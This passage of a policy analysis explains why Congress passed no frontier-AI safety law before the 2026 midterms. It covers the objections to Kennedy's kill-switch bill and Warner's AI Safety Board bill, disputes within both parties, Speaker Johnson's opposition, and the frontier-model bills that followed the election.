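Republican leaders in the Senate did not rule out legislation but gave little reason to expect it. Thune told Roll Call on 15 September that he was still working with Klobuchar and would see whether their bill "gets any traction" with so much else going on. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities, and did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote". Cruz said his committee was working hard towards a possible markup, which depended on bipartisan agreement. Several Republican senators said that regulation had not come up in any depth at their weekly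 policy lunch that day, despite the alarm over AI.

Expectations were even lower by the Senate's final week, when the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on consumer electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The measure would have done nothing about the safety of AI models. It was probably the easiest to agree on because high electricity bills affect voters in both parties and a weak measure draws little opposition.

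### Kennedy's request and Paul's objection

Kennedy chose unanimous consent because he did not expect an AI bill to pass through the ordinary process. He told Everett and Gold that passing one would be "impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the lame-duck session too, but that his own idea seemed achievable. He was not sure whether anyone would object.

A single objection can stop a bill, so the procedure suits small bills that everyone has had time to check. In April a senator used it for a bill to let Paducah, Kentucky, transfer three and a half acres to a Boys & Girls Club. The senator told colleagues that this was how the procedure should work, because "This isn't a national regulation", according to the floor record on congress.wiki (2026).

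Kennedy's bill was a modest national regulation. On the evening of 16 September Paul objected. He warned that Congress could kill innovation if it rushed to act before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026), a Turkish report that cites The Hill. The next day he told reporters that regulating "an entire industry" in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", Fox News reported.

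Paul had a good point about procedure, because Kennedy wanted the Senate to pass a requirement for a whole class of products without a hearing. Senators could have settled basic questions, such as which models the bill covered, in a single afternoon hearing. Paul was in a position to help because he chaired the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. One of its subcommittees, Hawley's, held a hearing on AI agents two weeks later.

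Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the episode Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation. Paul's objection is weak evidence of what the Senate wanted, because it would have stopped the bill even if the other 99 senators had supported it. Kennedy gave better evidence when he told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything. His bill was probably the easiest for Republicans to accept, because it came from a Republican, gave no official the power to order a shutdown and would have required companies to do something that most of them could already do.

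The bill would almost certainly not have become law before the elections even if Paul had stayed silent, because the House was leaving the next day and Johnson did not want to act.

### Warner's request and Cruz's objection

Warner tried the same procedure on 29 September with his much larger AI Safety Board bill. Roll Call reported that the bill did not yet have a number, which suggests it was very new. Warner said every member he had spoken to, in both parties, thought Congress needed to act. That may well be true, but it is much easier for members to agree that Congress should do something than to agree to a new regulator with binding powers.

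Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety, but he objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", and he wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner" and that a strong bill had to involve both parties.

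The complaint about haste was fair, since Warner wanted the Senate to create a regulator without a committee vote. But the complaint about closed lawmaking also applied to Cruz, who had spent weeks negotiating an unpublished bill with Thune and Klobuchar, while Warner had put his bill before the Senate.

Cruz also had a tactical reason to object. If Warner's bill had passed, he would have lost much of his influence over the final law, including his best chance to override state laws. His committee already had S. 2938, and he told the Senate he was still working on his own draft with Thune and Klobuchar.

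The objection had no practical effect on whether a law would pass before the elections, because the House had left for recess 12 days earlier. The House can pass bills in the brief sessions it holds during a recess, but only if both parties' leaders agree. Warner's request did, however, force Cruz to explain in public what he wanted changed, and negotiators could use his demand for judges, in particular, as a basis for talks.

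Schatz, the bill's co-sponsor, told reporters that the Senate should return early from the recess if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and should otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

### The caucus and the select committees

Some members responded by proposing new groups to work on AI. Fry and Subramanyam proposed the Innovators Caucus, which would focus on small AI businesses, bring them into policymaking and start work on a federal framework, according to Solender. A caucus is an informal group of members who share an interest. It can help them agree on a text, but it cannot hold a markup, issue a subpoena or send a bill to the floor. The focus on small firms is also poorly suited to frontier safety, since most of the bills aimed at frontier developers tried to avoid regulating small firms.

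A select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject, could do more because the chamber can give it staff, money and the power to demand documents. Solender reported that Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan one on AI if the party won the House. On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for one in the Senate to coordinate AI policy, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026).

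The September bills show why members might want a single committee. The Frontier Act is mainly about commerce, the Lieu–Moran bill would give new powers to the Department of Homeland Security, and S. 2938 would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. Different committees, each with its own chair and staff, oversee those departments. A select committee could compare the proposals and question the companies about all of them together. It might also have got further than Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar did with their separate letters to OpenAI.

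Existing committees rarely give up their power over legislation. The House set up a select committee on competition with China in 2023, for example, but gave it no authority to approve bills. Schumer's forums had already produced a roadmap, and the House task force had produced a report. Another investigative body could have improved the bills, but the Speaker would still have decided whether to schedule a vote on them.

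### Whether Congress ran out of time

A member who first became worried on 8 September had too little time to get a new bill through both chambers by 17 September. Lack of time is a poor explanation for why the older bills had not passed. S. 2938 had been before the Senate for almost a year. OpenAI had announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in eight weeks before the House left, although members were away for much of that period.

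Congress can also move fast after a shock. Solender lists three large bipartisan laws from 2021 and 2022, including the first major gun safety law in decades. That law followed the murder of 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May 2022. Senators negotiated a bill, both chambers passed it, and President Biden signed it on 25 June, 32 days after the shooting.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the 2026 Congress. By 2022, members had argued about guns for decades and knew the options well, whereas many members were new to frontier AI in 2026. The shooting had also killed people, a harm everyone understood, while the break-in at Hugging Face had hurt nobody. More importantly, the leaders of both chambers and the president wanted a gun bill in 2022, and they made room for it in the calendar.

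The full calendar in September 2026 also partly reflected the leaders' priorities. Johnson could have kept the House in session, and Thune could have started the process of ending debate on a bill.

### Whether members disagreed too much

Disagreement over what a law should contain was a more serious obstacle. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported on 25 September that lawmakers were finding little agreement on what to do. Ten days earlier, Roll Call had written that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support.

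Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Three Republican senators were promoting three different AI safety bills. Hawley wanted government testing, Kennedy wanted a switch that companies controlled, and Cruz wanted a law on catastrophic risk with a role for judges. On the day of Warner's request, Hawley published an article in The Washington Post supporting mandatory testing before release, which was close to one of Warner's main aims. Even so, Warner's bill would have needed another dozen Republicans to reach 60 votes.

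Democrats were divided as well. Klobuchar was negotiating with Thune and Cruz, while Cantwell was not part of the talks. Sanders wanted a ban that few of his colleagues had endorsed. Members also disagreed over state laws, in ways that did not match these other divisions.

Members usually disagree at the start of a negotiation. Congress resolves such disputes when leaders choose one bill, tell the committees to finish it and set a date for the vote, which forces members to decide which compromises they will accept. In September, no leader with control of the floor did this for any of the AI bills. Neither chamber voted even on a duty to report serious incidents, which several of the bills included.

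### Opposition from Trump and Republican leaders

Johnson's opposition alone was enough to stop a law before the elections, because he controlled what the House voted on. By the time of the White House lunch on 29 September, House members had been home for 12 days. After the lunch, Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate, but he did not commit to writing a bill.

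Trump's influence is harder to measure. His "hoax" post gave sponsors reason to expect a veto. Republican leaders therefore had less reason to spend scarce time on a bill that divided their party and that he might reject. But Trump does not seem to have threatened to veto any particular bill, and Thune thought he was open to persuasion. The accord Trump signed on 29 September even left open the possibility that its steps would eventually become law.

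Of the three explanations, opposition from Johnson and Trump was the most important. Another month in session would probably not have produced a law if the leaders and the disagreements had stayed the same. Even if members had agreed on a text, Johnson could have refused to schedule it, and his opponents would have needed a petition and more time than they had. With support from Johnson and Trump, the House might have passed a version of the Frontier Act. The Senate would then have had to settle the dispute over state laws in about two weeks, which was unlikely but not impossible, so disagreement there would probably have delayed a law anyway.

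### Whether Democrats had a reason to wait

By September, Democrats could hope to control at least one chamber from January. A party in that position may prefer to wait, since it can write a stronger bill later and campaign on the other party's failure to act. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported on 2 October that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress under Democratic control.

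Most of the visible evidence suggests that Democrats were not waiting for a majority. They asked Johnson to delay the recess, Warner tried to pass his bill, and Klobuchar worked on a compromise with two Republicans. The request to Johnson is weak evidence because he was never going to agree, so Democrats could safely make it. The stronger evidence is that Trahan had accepted an override of state laws to get Obernolte's support. That concession makes little sense if she planned to wait for a majority and write the bill without him.

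The delay helped members who wanted a stricter law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December Trahan had revised the Frontier Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. She was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined the new version. Although Democrats gained from the delay, this does not show that they caused it. They controlled neither chamber in September and could not have scheduled a vote.

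#### Voters and campaign money

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Congress had passed no general law on AI by then. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the figure would include people worried about electricity bills or a building site near their home as well as people worried about losing control of AI. It also does not show which bill they would have supported.

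Public concern gave members more reason to talk about AI before the election than to vote on it. A vote on a specific bill would have forced some of them to choose between worried voters and a president who opposed new rules. If they left for the recess without voting, they could still appeal to both.

Industry money may have added to the caution, though donors supported different approaches to regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and favours light national rules over state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect the industry's spending on the 2028 election to far exceed its spending on the midterms.

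This money can influence members of Congress who receive none of it, because they may fear that a rich group will pay for an opponent's advertisements. But there is no good evidence that the money decided what happened in September. Paul's objection fits his long record of opposing regulation, and Cruz had wanted to limit AI rules for years. OpenAI and Anthropic were both publicly asking for a law, even if they disagreed with legislators about what should be in it.

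### After the election

According to Giella (2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter of 19 November that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats after winning in states such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

A shortage of days was probably not the main problem in September. If it had been, at least one of the bills should have advanced during the lame-duck session, when the old Congress still had several weeks. None had become law by 5 December, and none appears to have entered the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. This was consistent so far with Kennedy's prediction about the lame-duck session.

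This is useful evidence against the explanation based on time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the election had also changed both parties' incentives. Democrats knew they would control the agenda within weeks, so they had much less reason to accept a compromise with Republicans in December. Republicans had more reason to want one because they were about to lose control of both chambers, although Trump could still veto whatever the next Congress passed.

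Members did spend part of the session on AI. Hashim and colleagues describe hearings in both chambers in the first week of December at which members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. They also list three serious bills on frontier models, and all three are new or rewritten:

- Trahan's revised Frontier Act.
- The MONITOR Act by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
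- A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release.

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The sponsors were writing for the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress had enacted it on the first day of the new session, its main duties would not have begun until July 2028.

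Senate Democrats were meanwhile debating how to set guardrails quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Hickenlooper wanted the next majority leader to have a plan ready on the first day. He suggested supporting outside evaluators, creating a select committee and perhaps banning recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, replied with his own plan, which Giella reports included mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint House-Senate committee.

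Hickok and Rotenberg wanted the new leaders not to repeat what they saw as Schumer's mistake in 2023, when he did much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. Their advice also applies to the private negotiations in September. If Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had published their draft before the recess, other senators could have spent the autumn debating its wording.

The main obstacle in September was that Speaker Johnson would not schedule a vote. The new Democratic majorities will remove it, because a Democratic Speaker can schedule one. But with 56 Senate seats, Democrats would still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House to override him.
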